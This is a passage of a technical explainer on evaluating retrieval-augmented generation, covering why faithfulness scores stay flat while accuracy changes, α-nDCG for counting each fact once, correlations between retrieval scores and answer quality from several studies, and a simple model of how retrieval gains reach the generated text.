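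### Why faithfulness can stay the same while accuracy changes

If generators mostly follow their passages, faithfulness will be high whether retrieval is good or bad. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared five strategies on 250 medical questions. Each strategy supplied ten passages from a collection of about 40,000, and GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers. "Evidence found" is the judge's estimate of how much of the necessary information the passages contained. "Relevancy" measures how directly the answer addressed the question.

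| Strategy | Evidence found | Faithfulness | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| BM25 and dense, merged | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Dense, then a cross-encoder | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Several rewordings of the query | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| MMR | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No passages | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The evidence score varied by 11 points across the strategies, but faithfulness varied by less than one point. Answers written without passages scored highest on faithfulness, but this is an artefact of the scoring software, which counts only contradictions.

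The flat scores have a simpler cause. The prompt told the generator to use only the passages and to report insufficient evidence if they did not contain enough information. A generator that obeys will be faithful whatever it receives, as the Lind example illustrates:

| Passages | Text | Faithfulness | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2, P4 and P6 | Gives her birthplace, husband and employer | 1 | 1 |
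| P2 and P3 | Gives only her husband | 1 | 1/3 |
| A page that wrongly gives Oslo as her birthplace | "Lind was born in Oslo." | 1 | 0 |

The biomedical study did not compare the answers with reference answers, so it cannot show whether accuracy varied in this way. The relevancy scores suggest that the answers differed somewhat. MMR found the least evidence and had the lowest relevancy, but its margin of error overlaps with those of the other strategies. An answer can also address a question directly and still be wrong. The sharp fall in relevancy without passages is clear, although the instruction to report insufficient evidence may explain some of it.

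Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared such automatic scores with human ratings. Two people rated a telecommunications company's RAG system on 96 questions, using a five-point scale for factual accuracy and relevance. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Automatic measures of faithfulness and hallucination correlated only weakly with the human ratings, which Brabant had expected because those measures do not use the right answer.

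### Retrieval scores and the quality of the answer

In Brabant's study, how well retrieval scores predicted the quality of the generated text depended on how he measured recall. When he counted the words of the annotated evidence that appeared in the retrieved passages, the correlation between recall and the human ratings was 0.35. When he counted a search as successful if it returned any passage from the right document, the correlation was only 0.05. Some documents had more than 14,000 words, so a passage from the right document often did not contain the answer.

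A retrieval score can also fall without much effect on the text. *ANN Search* (2026) examined the approximate searches that large dense systems use. It measured recall as the share of the ten nearest passages that the search returned, whether or not they contained the answer. Lowering this recall from 1.0 to 0.4 barely changed the answers' scores on three sets of questions.

Lowering recall to 0.4 meant replacing six of the ten nearest passages with the six next nearest, which probably contained much the same information. The scores were also coarse. They mainly used vectors to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference, which is a poor way to detect a single wrong name or date.

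### Counting each fact once

Unlike recall and ordinary nDCG, a measure called α-nDCG gives less credit for repeated facts. For the passage in position i, the gain is:

$$\text{gain}(i) = \sum_{f \,\in\, p_i} (1 - \alpha)^{\,n_f(i)}$$

The sum covers every wanted fact f in the passage, and n_f(i) is the number of higher-ranked passages that contain that fact. With the common setting α = 0.5, a fact is worth 1 the first time it appears, 0.5 the second time and 0.25 the third. The rest of the calculation matches nDCG.

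For the dense retriever's list of P2, P3 and P6, the gains are 1, 0.5 and 1, because P3 repeats the marriage:

$$\frac{1}{\log_2 2} + \frac{0.5}{\log_2 3} + \frac{1}{\log_2 4} = 1 + 0.315 + 0.5 = 1.815$$

The best possible list has no repeats and a total of 2.131, so the α-nDCG@3 is 1.815 / 2.131 = 0.85. The three methods compare as follows:

| List | nDCG@3 | α-nDCG@3 | Facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
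| BM25: P1, P5, P6 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 of 3 |
| Dense: P2, P3, P6 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 2 of 3 |
| MMR: P2, P6, P4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |

Ordinary nDCG gives the dense list and the MMR list the same perfect score, but α-nDCG gives the MMR list a higher score because it includes the employer.

### Fifteen retrieval systems and four pipelines

Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested whether α-nDCG predicts how many facts end up in the text. They combined five kinds of search with two rerankers, or none, to make 15 retrieval systems. Llama 70B wrote the texts in four pipelines:

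- GPT-Researcher with one query, which searches once with the user's request
- GPT-Researcher with three queries
- Bullet List, which writes ten queries, extracts facts from the results and groups them
- LangGraph, which searches, looks for gaps in what it has found and searches again

The test material came from two 2024 TREC tasks. NeuCLIR had 19 detailed requests for reports and a collection of more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The RAG track had 55 shorter questions, such as why trade-offs matter to the success of a business. Each text's score was the share of required facts that it stated with a citation to a document containing them.

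The next table shows how strongly this score correlated with two retrieval scores, α-nDCG and ordinary relevance-based nDCG. "Per topic" compares individual texts, and "per system" compares the averages of the 15 retrieval systems.

| Task and pipeline | Per topic, α-nDCG | Per topic, relevance | Per system, α-nDCG | Per system, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
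| NeuCLIR, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| NeuCLIR, Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| NeuCLIR, LangGraph | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| RAG track, one query | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| RAG track, three queries | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| RAG track, Bullet List | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

For individual reports, covering the facts mattered much more than finding relevant documents. With one query on NeuCLIR, coverage, measured by α-nDCG, had a correlation of 0.56 with the text's score and accounted for about 31% of the variation, while relevance accounted for only 2%. The difference was smaller on the RAG track, probably because one very relevant document can often answer a short question.

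Part of the advantage comes from the scoring. The researchers scored the retrieved documents and the generated texts against the same list of facts, so if few documents contained the listed facts for a topic, both scores were likely to be low. A text also got no credit for a fact without a suitable citation, so facts from the model's memory did not count.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage scores predict the text better than relevance scores. The averages for whole systems don't support this, since relevance did as well as α-nDCG or slightly better in five of the seven rows. With another evaluator, which did not require citations, the two were again almost equal for the one-query pipeline on NeuCLIR (0.68 for α-nDCG and 0.69 for relevance). A developer choosing a retriever might therefore do about as well with an ordinary relevance test.

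The correlations for whole systems also rest on only 15 points, so a correlation below about 0.51 could easily be due to chance, and a single outlier can change the correlation a lot. For the three-query pipeline on the RAG track, one system scored 0.263 while all the others scored between 0.512 and 0.620. Without that system, the published averages give a correlation with α-nDCG of about 0.70 instead of 0.40.

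BM25 affects the correlation even more. Three of the 15 systems began with a BM25 search, and they had the lowest α-nDCG scores on the RAG track. Without them, the one-query pipeline's correlation drops from 0.69 to about 0.06 on the RAG track and from 0.81 to about 0.53 on NeuCLIR. Replacing a weak retriever with a good one therefore improved the text, but on the RAG track a developer could not have used α-nDCG to choose among the good ones.

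### Pipelines that search more than once

The texts on the RAG track contained these shares of the required facts:

| Pipeline | BM25 | Dense (Qwen3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.496 | 0.592 |
| Three queries | 0.512 | 0.603 |
| Bullet List (ten queries) | 0.602 | 0.662 |

Dense retrieval beat BM25 in all three pipelines, but its lead shrank from about 10 points with one query to 6 with ten. BM25 with ten queries did slightly better than dense retrieval with one. The pipelines also differ in how they process documents, so the number of queries may not explain the whole improvement.

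LangGraph, which searches repeatedly, depended least on the retriever. On NeuCLIR, it scored 0.490 with BM25, compared with 0.449 for a single query. With the strongest one-query system, which merged three searches and reranked the results, it lowered the score from 0.611 to 0.546. Repeated searching made up for some of BM25's weakness but didn't improve the text in general. The retrieval scores are based on searches with the user's original request, but LangGraph wrote most of its own queries, so the scores cover only part of what it received.

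### Missing facts and false statements

Samuel and colleagues left faithfulness out of the study because they attribute it to the generator. Their main results therefore concern omissions, not false statements.

They did measure factual accuracy in a smaller experiment, in which a model wrote articles about news events from videos. Across ten retrieval systems, the share of correct information ranged from 81.5% to 94.5% and had a correlation of 0.65 with α-nDCG. Coverage had a correlation of −0.58 with α-nDCG, but it varied only between 86.6% and 90.9%. The researchers think the model already knew about most of the events, which were from 2015 to 2023, so retrieval mainly helped it get the details right. Ten systems is a small sample, but the result suggests that better retrieval can reduce false statements even when it doesn't add facts.

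### How much of a retrieval gain reaches the text

A simple model explains why better retrieval helps a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Let c be the chance that the passages contain a required fact. Let u be the chance that the generator includes the fact if the passages contain it, and m the chance that it supplies the fact from memory if they don't. Then:

$$\text{fact recall} = c\,u + (1 - c)\,m$$

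If better retrieval raises c by Δc, fact recall rises by Δc (u − m), where u − m is how much more likely the generator is to state a fact when it has a passage for it.

In Krishna and colleagues' system, the passages had almost no effect on what the generator wrote, so u and m were nearly equal and better retrieval could not make the text more accurate. For an obscure subject such as Lind, m is close to zero, and almost any fact in the text has to come from a passage. For well-known subjects, m is high and retrieval can add less.

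The RAG track allows a rough estimate of u, because facts without a supporting citation did not count and m was therefore close to zero. BM25's first 20 documents contained 70.8% of the required facts, and the one-query text stated 49.6%. With dense retrieval, the figures were 89.9% and 59.2%. In both cases the generator used about two thirds of the facts available to it, and the gain in the text was about half of the 19-point gain in retrieval. The ratio was similar in the DPR tests on Natural Questions, where retrieval improved by 19 points and answers by 9. The estimate of u is probably a little high, since the pipeline could process up to 50 documents and the later ones may have contained more of the facts.

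By this estimate, the text would omit a third of the facts even with perfect retrieval. Any further gains would have to come from improving the generator or how the pipeline extracts and organises the facts.

The model covers only omissions. False statements depend on whether the passages are true and on how closely the generator follows them, and a generator that uses its passages well will also repeat their errors. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, a generator followed the same false sentence anywhere from nearly always to as little as 6% of the time, depending on the instruction, which retrieval cannot control.

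Retrieval can also make answers less consistent, because different wordings of the same question can retrieve different passages. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reworded questions and checked whether 16 older language models still gave the same answers. Adding passages from a BM25 search reduced errors overall, but some questions that the models had always answered wrongly now got different answers depending on the wording. These unstable answers were most common where different wordings led BM25 to different documents.
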